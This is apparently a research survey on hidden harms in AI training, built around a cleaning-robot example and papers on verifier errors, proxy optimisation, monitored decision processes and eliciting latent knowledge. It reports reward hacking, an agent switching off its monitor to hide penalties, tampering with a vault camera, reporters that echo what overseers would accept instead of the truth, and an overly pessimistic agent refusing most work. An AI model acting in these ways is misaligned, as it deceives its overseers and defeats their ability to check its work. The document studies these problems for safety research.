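Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a similar result for language models that learn from automated checks. A program called a verifier rewards each response that passes its check, such as code that runs correctly on a set of tests. Some wrong responses also pass, and Moya and colleagues call these accepted errors. They compare a world where every accepted response is correct with one where some are errors. The training record has the same distribution in both, even if it includes the model's parameters and gradients.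 An alarm that relies on this record therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are accepted errors.

Knowing that some accepted responses are errors is not enough to identify them reliably. For any monitor and any accepted response, there is a world consistent with the record in which the monitor mislabels that response at least half the time. No correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also making correct responses rarer. In another world consistent with the same record, the correct responses are errors and the errors are correct, so a change that helps in one world makes things worse in the other. Similarly, a robot that gave up solvent B would gain 9 if the vapour is harmful and lose 1 if it is not.

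These results rule out guarantees that hold in every possible world, but a monitor with good assumptions about which responses tend to be wrong could still do better than chance. Moya and colleagues also show that audits can help by revealing whether an accepted response is correct, which rules out every possible world where the audit would have had a different result. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing some responses led to fewer accepted errors and more correct responses. But the auditor has to know the right answer, and someone who audited the cleaning robot by inspecting the floor again would learn nothing about the air.

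### How training can move harm out of sight

Feedback that contains no information about the vapour can still increase it. Suppose the supervisor at first overlooks the streaks. Both solvents then look worth 5, and the robot uses each half the time. If the vapour is harmful, the average true return is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−5) = −0.5. When she notices the streaks and objects, solvent A's apparent return falls to 4, so the robot switches to solvent B for every cleaning and the true return falls to −5. Her objection was correct and removed an average harm of 0.5 from streaks, but it added an average harm of 5 from vapour.

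This example, again an inference from the model, depends on the streak-free solvent being the one that gives off the vapour. If solvent A produced both, objecting to the streaks would have reduced both harms. An agent can also create such a trade-off itself. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot, rewarded for an environment free of messes, that may cover a mess with something it can't see through. That robot must find the mess before hiding it, whereas the robot with the solvents shifts the harm without detecting it.

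Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a reason to expect such trade-offs to be common. They build on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In the AI version, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work. If a quality has a true value of w and the evaluation gives it a weight of r, the agent acts as if its weight were

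λr + (1 − λ)w

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. A quality that nobody evaluates gets only (1 − λ)w. Under these assumptions, the agent puts less effort into it than would be best.

For example, suppose a robot has 10 minutes to divide between wiping off streaks and airing the room. The true value of each task is the square root of the minutes spent on it, and λ is 0.5. The supervisor evaluates only the streaks.

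| Division of time | Minutes on streaks | Minutes on airing | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Supervisor gives streaks a weight of 1 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Supervisor gives streaks a weight of 3 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 3.83 |

The more the overseer rewards a dry floor, the less time the robot spends airing the room. The formula is optimistic about the robot because it gives even an unevaluated quality part of its true weight, whereas a robot that does not represent air quality has no reason to air the room at all. On the other hand, Wang and Huang assume that effort on one quality never improves another. If opening a window also dried the floor faster, rewarding a dry floor would improve the air.

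They argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because people have to check how each pair of tools works together as well as how each tool works alone. With 10 tools there are 45 pairs, so there are 55 things to check. With 100 tools there are 5,050. An evaluation that checks five things per tool would cover 91% of the total with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This calculation treats every pair as relevant and all gaps as equally serious, so the coverage figures do not measure how much harm goes unseen.

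Moya and colleagues examine how the share of errors among accepted responses changes during training. Accepted errors earn rewards like any other accepted response, which tends to increase their share. Learning what distinguishes correct responses from rejected ones may also favour errors over correct responses, or it may favour correct responses over errors. If it favours correct responses strongly enough, the share of errors falls. Otherwise, the reward can rise while the proportion of correct responses falls. For example, if the verifier accepts 50% of responses at first and 10% of those are errors, 45% of all responses are correct. If it later accepts 80% and half of those are errors, only 40% are correct.

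### When an objective leaves out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that keeps optimising an objective covering only some of the things a person values. It describes the world as a list of attributes, such as the cleanliness of the floor and the quality of the air. The person wants more of each, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum. According to the paper's Theorem 1, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

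Their main example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and they start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is less than the original 16 and the 20 that 5 of each would give.

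Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes. Choose any level of utility, however low. The robot eventually pushes the person's utility to that level or below, whatever path it takes, if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this as a requirement that certain sets of states be compact, meaning closed and bounded. They must be compact for every level of utility.
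- At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. If the air can get only slightly worse, the damage is limited.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that optimisation makes anything worse. In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally, but the objective includes only happiness. Optimisation ends with a total of about 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each and a small gain if it started with 2 of each. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any values that limit how bad things can get, even though optimisation can also do harm under such values.

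Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Optimisation that reaches its goal then leaves people worse off than they started. In the cleaning example, the omitted attribute is the absence of vapour. Actual Balance holds if the vapour is so harmful that no amount of shine on the floor makes up for filling the room with it, and fails if the vapour is harmless. The supervisor's feedback is the same in both cases, so she can't learn from it whether the theorem applies to her robot.

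The theorems cover only the end of the optimisation, not how soon the damage begins. They also assume that raising any attribute uses up resources, so the robot always gains something by letting the air get worse. If the robot had a third solvent that left no streaks and gave off no vapour, it would have no reason to choose solvent B.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the robot hold constant every attribute its objective omits, or that a person regularly update the objective to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. Neither remedy works in the example, because the robot does not represent the affected attribute and the supervisor has not thought of it. Neth suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse overall, even if nobody knows why. This could work if the staff soon developed headaches, but Neth acknowledges that such effects may be delayed and may have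 other causes.

Could designers simply describe what they value in more detail? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum amount of information that an objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and what the agent would achieve with an arbitrary objective. Suppose p is one in a million, acceptable performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes. That is a small amount of data, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive because describing a single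 outcome of a complex task might take terabytes. They also assume that the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of another. This assumption may make the designer's job harder than it is in practice.

When a harm is unseen, what the information is about matters more than how much of it there is. A terabyte of comparisons between floors may contain no information about the air. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, limiting how strongly an agent optimises can make even a poor objective useful. In the solvent example, the robot that picked a solvent at random averaged −0.5 if the vapour was harmful, while the one that fully optimised the supervisor's feedback got −5.

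### Deceptive inflation without a deceiver

The robot's switch to solvent B counts as deceptive inflation if the vapour is harmful, because neither the definition nor the proof of Theorem 4.5 depends on what the agent can see. If the vapour is harmless, the supervisor's rating is accurate and the robot does not meet the definition. The robot's training, internal workings and behaviour are the same in both cases, so whether it counts as deceptive depends only on chemistry that neither it nor the supervisor knows about.

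This consequence is an inference, since Lang and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything. It also fits awkwardly with their definition, which is based on causing false beliefs. The supervisor already believed that cleaning was safe before the robot chose a solvent. That belief was true of solvent A and became false when the robot switched.

Lang and colleagues mention work by Ward and others from 2023 that makes intention part of the definition of deception. By that definition, the robot deceives nobody in either world. The definition without intention still helps a supervisor who wants to know whether her ratings are too high, because the vapour does the same damage whether or not the robot knows about it. But intention matters for choosing a remedy. Overseers might catch an agent concealing what it knows if they question it or examine its internal workings. The robot has no knowledge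 of the vapour to conceal, so a search for a lie would find nothing and could give the supervisor false confidence in solvent B.

### What the evaluator already knows

Feedback can teach a robot to avoid a harm that nobody observes if its supervisor already suspects the harm. Suppose she has read that streak-free solvents often give off harmful vapours, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that solvent B does. She starts to favour solvent A once that chance passes 10%, so she prefers A about 88% of the time, and the robot learns to use it. Her feedback passes on what she has read, even though neither she nor the robot has detected any vapour.

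How well this works depends on how accurate her belief is. If she puts the probability at 5%, the robot goes on using solvent B. If the vapour is in fact harmless, a belief of 30% lowers the return by 1 per cleaning. She could also suspect the wrong product. Solvent A might have a strong but harmless smell that leads her to give it a 30% chance of causing a harm of 10. Its apparent return would fall to 1, and she would choose solvent B about 98% of the time. The robot would then learn to use the dangerous solvent more reliably than if she had suspected nothing. More cleanings would not correct any of these beliefs, because she never sees a result that contradicts them.

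Sometimes only a few evaluators know about the harm. Suppose 20% of supervisors are sure that the vapour is harmful and the rest have never considered it. The average apparent return of solvent B is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3, so averaging their estimates would favour solvent A. But ordinary training pools their choices. The informed supervisors almost never choose solvent B, while the others choose it 73% of the time, so it is chosen in about 58% of all comparisons and the robot learns to use it. About 32% of the supervisors would have to know about the vapour before the robot switched, compared with just over 10% if training averaged their estimates. Because each comparison records only a choice, an expert who expects a serious harm has little more influence than one who is fairly sure of a small one.

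Amodei and colleagues suggest a more general kind of background knowledge. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. An agent could start from that assumption without any feedback. But it can apply the assumption only to changes it represents, and the robot does not represent changes to the air.

### Visible signs of a hidden harm

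Evaluators can also steer an agent away from a harm they don't know about, if the harm comes with something they dislike. Suppose solvent B leaves a film on the windows, and the supervisor's dislike of the film lowers the solvent's apparent return by 2 points, to 3. The robot therefore uses solvent A, and the staff breathe clean air even though nobody has thought about vapour.

The supervisor's original feedback gives the right result only while the robot has no way to remove the film. If the robot can wipe the windows for a penalty of 0.2, using solvent B and then wiping appears to return 4.8, which is better than solvent A, but the true return is −5.2. Neth makes the same point about proxies in general, arguing that optimisation can separate two features that ordinarily go together, because an agent that values only one of them will give up the other to get more of it.

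A correlation can fail without any such clever behaviour. A new solvent might give off the same vapour but leave no film, so the robot would have no reason to avoid it. The robot would also needlessly avoid a harmless solvent that happened to leave a film.

The supervisor could avoid the wiping problem by objecting to the use of solvent B itself. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that judge outcomes from those that judge actions directly, and their results on catastrophe apply only to the first kind. If the robot loses points whenever it opens the bottle, it gains nothing by wiping the windows afterwards. But the supervisor needs a reason to object to the bottle, and to extend her objection to another product with the same vapour, she or the robot would have to know what the two solvents have in common.

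## How should an agent act when some losses can never be observed?

A supervisor who has never thought of vapour cannot teach a robot to avoid it, but a robot may be able to tell when nobody has judged its work. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, it should not take the lack of feedback to mean that the owner doesn't mind wet floors. An agent in this position can plan for losses it never sees, for example by assuming they are as bad as possible.

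### Rewards that a monitor can hide

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the reward for every action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a monitor, such as the owner or a sensor, that either reveals each reward or returns "unobserved". Hidden rewards still count towards the agent's total, so a spill lowers it by the same amount when the owner is out. The monitor can also have its own states and penalties. For instance, the agent may be able to switch it on, with a small penalty for each step of feedback.

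An agent that counts unobserved rewards as zero has a reason to avoid feedback. Suppose it moves between three rooms. Going from the middle room to the left one gives a reward of −10, and coming back gives 2. Going to the right one gives −1, and coming back gives 1. If the agent switches the monitor off on the way left and on for the way back, it records a gain of 2 per round trip. The true total is −8, whereas going right and back would total 0.

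Parisi and colleagues compared several ways of handling hidden rewards in a grid of nine squares, some of which carried a penalty of 10. Receiving feedback reduced the agent's reward by 0.2 per step. An agent that counted hidden rewards as zero walked over the penalty squares with the monitor off. One that left steps with hidden rewards out of its calculations learned to request feedback at every step. The method that worked in every version was to average the rewards the agent had seen for each action in each state, and to use that average whenever the monitor hid the reward. With this method, a robot whose owner has objected to a spill expects the same penalty for spilling water when the owner is out.

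They prove that this method finds the best policy in a finite environment under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and each reward must be observable in at least some circumstances. Any reward the monitor reveals must also be the true one.

### Assuming the worst

If some reward is never observable, the agent may be unable to tell several possible worlds apart, because they produce the same observations with the same probabilities whatever it does. Parisi and colleagues call a problem solvable if a single policy is best in every world that the agent cannot distinguish from the real one, and unsolvable otherwise. If the monitor hides every reward, the problem is hopeless, because the agent learns nothing about what is good or bad in its environment.

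Suppose the cleaning robot receives one reward for the floor and another for the air. The floor reward is 4 with solvent A and 5 with solvent B. The monitor shows that solvent A does nothing to the air, but it always returns "unobserved" for solvent B, whose vapour could cause any harm from 0 to 10. This problem is unsolvable because solvent B is better only if the harm is below 1, which the robot can never observe. If the harm could not exceed 0.5, the problem would be solvable without observing the harm, because solvent B would be better in every case.

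For unsolvable problems, Parisi and colleagues suggest the policy π that maximises

min J_m(π), taken over every world m that the agent cannot rule out

where J_m(π) is the policy's average return in world m. This policy is called minimax-optimal. To find it, the agent can give every never-observable reward its lowest possible value and then plan as usual.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with an agent that can go in three directions. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never observes which, however often it goes left. After enough attempts, it assumes left leads to a snake and takes the gold, even though it may miss the treasure.

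By the same reasoning, the cleaning robot values solvent B at 5 − 10 = −5 and chooses solvent A. This choice is better by 9 per cleaning if the vapour causes a harm of 10. If the vapour is harmless, the choice is worse by 1 per cleaning, and the robot will keep making it indefinitely because no feedback can show that solvent B is harmless. The robot also ignores how likely the harm is. If there is only a 1% chance of that harm, choosing solvent A loses 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.9 per cleaning on average.

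### Looking before assuming the worst

At first, an agent cannot tell whether a reward is unobservable or just hard to observe. Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, giving untried actions a high value and lowering it if the results are worse than expected. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show how this can fail in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*. In their example, an agent in a corridor has a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end. It sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which reduces its reward. Without the button, it never sees a result that would lower its estimates, so both coins keep the same high value. The agent takes the nearer coin every time and never presses the button.

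They solve this by making exploration independent of reward. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. It divides the logarithm of the number of steps so far by the lowest count, and if the result exceeds a threshold, it heads for the least-tried action. Otherwise it acts on its current estimates. They prove that the agent keeps trying everything but spends a shrinking share of its time exploring, so it learns the best policy if every reward is observable somewhere. In tests with four simulated environments and five kinds of monitor, this was the only one of six methods to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs throughout.

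Exploring so evenly is slow. With a threshold of 0.01, an agent that has taken a million steps will still explore until it has tried every action in every state about 1,400 times. The proof also doesn't cover rewards that are never observable. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues handles those as well, by combining three rules:

1. The agent is optimistic about what it can measure. It adds a bonus of c/√N to each average reward, where N is the number of times it has observed that reward. With c = 1, an average of 0.1 counts as 0.6 after 4 observations and 0.2 after 100. The full version has similar bonuses for the monitor's costs and for uncertainty about where actions lead.
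2. The agent is pessimistic about rewards it has never observed and gives them the lowest possible value. Otherwise the bonus for a never-observable reward would never shrink, and the agent would keep going back to it.
3. In some episodes, the agent ignores ordinary rewards and earns points for revealing rewards it has never seen. Otherwise its pessimism could put it off actions whose rewards it would have observed after a few more tries.

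The third rule needs a way to decide when to give up. After n failed attempts to observe a reward, the agent calculates the highest chance of observing it that is still plausible:

1 − e^(−b/n)

The number b sets the agent's required level of confidence. With b = 3, the highest plausible chance of success is 26% after 10 failures, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. The incentive to keep looking shrinks as this chance falls. The experimental settings allowed about 1,850 looking episodes in the first 10,000 episodes, but only about 2,300 in the first 100,000.

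Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within a chosen distance ε of minimax-optimal at all but a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

|S| × |A| × H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode and γ is the discount factor. The last term, ρ, is the smallest chance of observing a reward, among rewards that can be observed at all. If ρ falls from 100% to 5%, the limit becomes 20 times as large. They also show that no algorithm could do much better in this respect.

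### What the experiments measured

The main test was a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several squares whose reward the monitor never revealed. The new algorithm learned to reach the treasure without entering those squares, even when the monitor revealed other rewards only 5% of the time. The earlier exploration method kept entering them. An agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps on average.

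This comparison favors pessimism in two ways. The earlier method started with random guesses about unseen rewards, and Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also eventually become minimax-optimal if its initial guesses were pessimistic. The hidden squares were also worth −10, the lowest possible value, so assuming the worst happened to be correct. The test did not measure how much an agent would lose by avoiding harmless squares.

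The new algorithm also did better than the earlier one on 43 of 48 other benchmarks and about equally well on the remaining five. Every reward in those benchmarks was observable in some circumstances. The results are good evidence that the algorithm explores efficiently, but they provide little evidence about pessimism.

### Carrying rewards over to unmonitored places

These algorithms learn about each state separately, so a robot that learns not to spill water in the kitchen learns nothing about the bathroom. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) instead used a neural network that predicts rewards from a state's features. A simulated robot watered plants in a room where the monitor worked only in the left half. It earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. It never observed a reward in the right half,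 but it tended the plants there about as well as those in the left.

The problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot cannot rule out a world in which watering plants on the right does harm. The network succeeded because the rewards followed the same pattern on both sides. An agent that assumed watering on the right was harmful would have let half the plants dry out.

The researchers then added four cacti to the right half, with a penalty of 1 for watering a cactus. The robot's input distinguished cacti from other plants, but the robot watered both at a similar rate. In the 2026 version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling also divided the network's average squared error in the unmonitored half by its error in the monitored half. The ratio was 1.004 without cacti and more than 2 billion with them. The second ratio is so large mainly because the network's error in the monitored half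 was almost zero.

To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 networks with different random starting points. The predictions of such networks tend to be similar for familiar things and to differ for unfamiliar ones. The robot repeatedly drew ten networks at random and planned for either the average of the worst five or the single worst. In this test, it could learn about both ordinary plants and cacti in the monitored half, and it met five new kinds of plant in the other half. Without the extra caution, it watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half. Both cautious versions watered that new kind about 80% less often, and they watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than the version without extra caution.

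### How fast losses build up

An older theory, partial monitoring, covers a simpler situation, in which a learner faces the same choice repeatedly. In each round it picks an action, suffers a loss and receives a signal that may not reveal the loss. Its regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single action. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorted problems with two possible outcomes into four classes, according to how fast regret must grow with the number of rounds, T. Bartók and colleagues gave a nearly complete classification for finite problems in 2014. According to *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023), that classification did not cover problems with degenerate or duplicate actions.

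The solvent example can illustrate all four classes. Suppose ventilation varies, so solvent B's vapour harms people after some cleanings but not others, and the robot doesn't know how often.

| Class | Growth of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | The harm never exceeds 0.5, so solvent B is always better |
| Easy | √T | Each use of solvent B reveals whether the vapour did harm |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Only an air test that costs more than the cleaning is worth reveals the harm |
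| Hopeless | T | Nothing reveals the harm |

After a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, regret is about 1,000 in an easy problem, 10,000 in a hard one and 1,000,000 in a hopeless one. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero in the easy and hard classes but not in the hopeless one. These labels can be misleading because they describe only how fast regret grows with the number of rounds. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that existing bounds for easy problems contain a constant that can be arbitrarily large.

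Minimising the worst possible regret is also different from maximising the worst possible return. In the earlier comparison of two worlds with identical feedback, the robot kept its worst regret to 0.9 per cleaning by using solvent B one time in ten. Its return was 3.1 if the vapour was harmful and 4.1 if it was harmless. A robot that maximises its worst possible return always uses solvent A and gets 4 in either world. When the possible loss is an injury, it is hard to justify exposing people to the vapour in one cleaning out of ten just to balance the regrets in the two worlds.

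### When the feedback looks complete

Pessimism depends on a signal that a reward is missing. The original solvent example has no such signal, because the supervisor has never thought about the air and so does not decline to judge it. She inspects a clean floor and rates solvent B at 5. The robot therefore receives a reward of 5 when the true reward is −5, so the monitor is not truthful. Kazemipour and colleagues assume a truthful monitor to exclude cases such as a monitor that always returns zero, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave untruthful rewards to future research.

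With this supervisor, the algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues would teach the robot to use solvent B. After she first rates solvent B, the robot has observed a reward for it and stops assuming the worst, and her later ratings are also 5. The looking episodes do not help, because the robot already has a rating for each solvent. Scoring the air separately would not help either if the robot counted the absence of a complaint as a score of zero.

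One reply is to change how people give feedback. The supervisor could fill in a form that says "floor: 5, air: not checked", so the robot receives "unobserved" for the air instead of a zero. But somebody has to think to include air on the form. A line for "any other effects" would cover the vapour, but the supervisor could never mark that line as checked for either solvent.

An agent could treat unfamiliarity as a warning when it cannot observe the loss itself. The 500 networks disagreed about the new plants without anyone having to suspect them, and a robot could be similarly careful with a bottle it had never used. But this caution would end once the supervisor had approved a few floors cleaned with solvent B. The networks would learn from her ratings and agree that the solvent was worth 5, although nobody had tested the air.

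In their paper on monitored decision processes, Parisi and colleagues suggest that an agent with an untruthful monitor could hold a belief about the true reward instead of accepting the reward it receives. The robot might then suspect that every rating is incomplete. But to prefer solvent A, it would need a reason to suspect solvent B more.

### The cost of distrusting everything

Suppose the robot assumes the worst about the air whichever solvent it uses. Solvent A is then worth 4 − 10 = −6 and solvent B 5 − 10 = −5, so the robot goes back to solvent B. Pessimism led it to choose solvent A earlier only because it had learned from the monitor that solvent A was safe. Being equally pessimistic about both subtracts 10 from each, so the robot ranks them as if it had ignored the air.

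If the robot can also do nothing, for a guaranteed return of 0, it stops cleaning. Almost every useful action has some effect that nobody has measured, so a consistently pessimistic agent would refuse most work. Doing nothing may also have unmeasured effects, such as mould on a dirty floor. If those could also cost 10, doing nothing is worth −10 and the robot cleans with solvent B. The result depends on which effects the robot treats as unmeasured and how bad it thinks they could be. In the simulations, the researchers supplied the lowest possible reward. In a real building, that number would be a guess, and if the possible harm has no limit, the robot can't use the worst case to choose between actions.

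Caution can be a matter of degree, as it was for the plant-watering robot. Suppose the cleaning robot has 20 models of the reward, and one of them predicts that solvent B's vapour causes a harm of 10. The average prediction for solvent B is 4.5, so a robot that decided by the average would use it. A more cautious robot that decided by the worst five predictions, which average 3, would use solvent A. If that one model predicted a harm of only 1.5, the worst five would average 4.7 and the cautious robot would also use solvent B. The cautious robot can therefore accept small risks and avoid large ones, provided that at least one model predicts the harm.

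An agent could also be pessimistic only about departures from familiar practice. If cleaners have used solvent A for 30 years without falling ill, that is some evidence that it is safe, even if nobody has measured the air. The robot would keep using solvent A, but it would also reject a safer new solvent until somebody had shown that it was safer.

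## Can honest questioning of the agent reveal a harm its overseers missed?

An agent that assumes the worst about every unmeasured effect gives up good options along with bad ones. If it already knows which effects are harmful, its overseers could ask it. But they would need a way to train it to answer honestly about facts they cannot check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem and looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case.

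### The diamond in the vault

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery. For each of many possible sequences of actions, a neural network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. The system then chooses a sequence whose forecast would look good to a person.

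Some forecasts look good only because somebody has interfered with the camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. To forecast that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor has to account for the picture, so its internal calculations must reflect the tampering in some way. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might fool them all. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

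To do this, developers could attach a second network, called the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. They would train it on simple scenarios where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly when people cannot follow events.

Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. One, the direct translator, looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. For instance, the predictor may represent what is at each point in space, while the owner thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The translator finds the points where the diamond is and gives the matching answer. The other reporter works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues call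 it the evaluation simulator, because the judge need not be a person.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Evaluation simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only when the picture is fake, and people cannot label those cases correctly from the video. If the training data includes such a case, a fooled person will label it "yes", and training will favour the evaluation simulator.

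### Two attempts to tell the reporters apart

Christiano and colleagues developed their ideas through a kind of game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a plausible situation where it would fail. One such situation is enough to reject the method.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would give the wrong answer, but the direct translator would give the right one.

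The counterexample is a reporter that imitates an exceptionally thorough person who checks all 100 flaws. It matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. But if the AI system later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, this reporter will report that nothing is wrong. AI assistants could teach people more science, but Christiano and colleagues point out that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than explaining it to people. In that case, people would still lack some of the system's knowledge.

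Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for the amount of computation it uses. The evaluation simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But translation may take more computation as the predictor gets larger. Suppose imitating a person takes a million steps. If translation takes 1,000 steps, the penalty favours the direct translator. With a much larger predictor, translation might take 10 million steps, and the penalty would favour the evaluation simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive than the others, because sufficiently difficult training questions might make imitation take a lot of computation too.

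### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues later gave the problem a mathematical form. In their terms, an answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable:

honest answer = the value y that maximises P_A(Y = y | O)

Here Y is the fact in question, O is everything the agent observes, and P_A stands for the agent's own probabilities.

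A football referee can make an honest but false call for two reasons. The referee may lack information, as when assistants who are right 99% of the time make a rare mistake and the referee passes it on. Or the referee may have a mistaken picture of the world, such as wrongly believing that the assistants have taken bribes, and so ignore their correct report.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. As an agent becomes more capable, its probabilities approach the correct ones. When the observations settle the question, the correct probability of the true answer is 1, so the agent's own probability eventually passes 50% and its best guess is true. This is a reason to reward true answers in the hope of getting honest ones. The result does not help with the vapour if the robot's observations don't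 settle whether the air is harmful.

### The impossibility theorems

In the theorems, an evaluator gives an answer 1 point if it matches her own best guess and 0 otherwise. The theorems are about agents that earn the highest possible average score in every training situation.

An evaluator's mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about her verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. By Theorem 5.1, if she makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent with the highest score is an evaluation simulator.

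For example, suppose the robot is 90% sure that a solvent gives off vapour. If the supervisor misjudges 20% of cases at random, she will say there is vapour with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the honest answer still scores higher. But if she recognises vapour only 20% of the time when it is present, and never reports it when it is absent, she will say there is vapour with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The robot then scores higher by answering "no vapour", although it is 90% sure that this is false.

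Developers could avoid this by asking only questions that the evaluator can judge correctly. Theorem 5.2 shows that even this restriction does not guarantee honesty. The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If nothing in the training method selects between agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator.

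The proof compares the goal of giving true answers with the goal of giving answers that the evaluator will accept. Because she is always right in training, the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that seeks her acceptance therefore gets a perfect score, and a training method that favours neither goal may select it. When she is wrong in a new situation, that agent repeats her mistake.

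The theorem's most important condition is indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it might produce either. If a method is indifferent, it follows almost immediately that it might produce the wrong agent. The theorem shows that perfect feedback does not remove this ambiguity, so developers need something else that favours the honest agent. It gives no estimate of how likely the method is to produce the evaluation simulator, and even a one-in-a-million chance would be consistent with it.

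Theorem 5.1 does not rely on indifference, but it does require that the agent's answers affect the world only through its score and that the best answers depend on circumstances. It holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions.

### What the theorems leave open

Real training methods tend to find some solutions more easily than others. They might find honest reporters more easily than evaluation simulators, but nobody has shown that they do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its oversight is, in the hope that the model will extrapolate to the case of an ideal evaluator.

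Developers could also look inside the model, since two agents that give identical answers may arrive at them differently. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, no longer pursues most of the approaches in it and now works mainly on explaining why a network behaves as it does, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. Another ARC publication, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to monitor networks during training and record structure as it forms, because every practical inspection of a finished network could in principle fail to reveal how it works.

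A related idea is to detect when an output looks good for an unusual reason, such as a picture in front of the lens. This would apply directly to the vault, but the same post describes the work as "mostly on the back burner" and says nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

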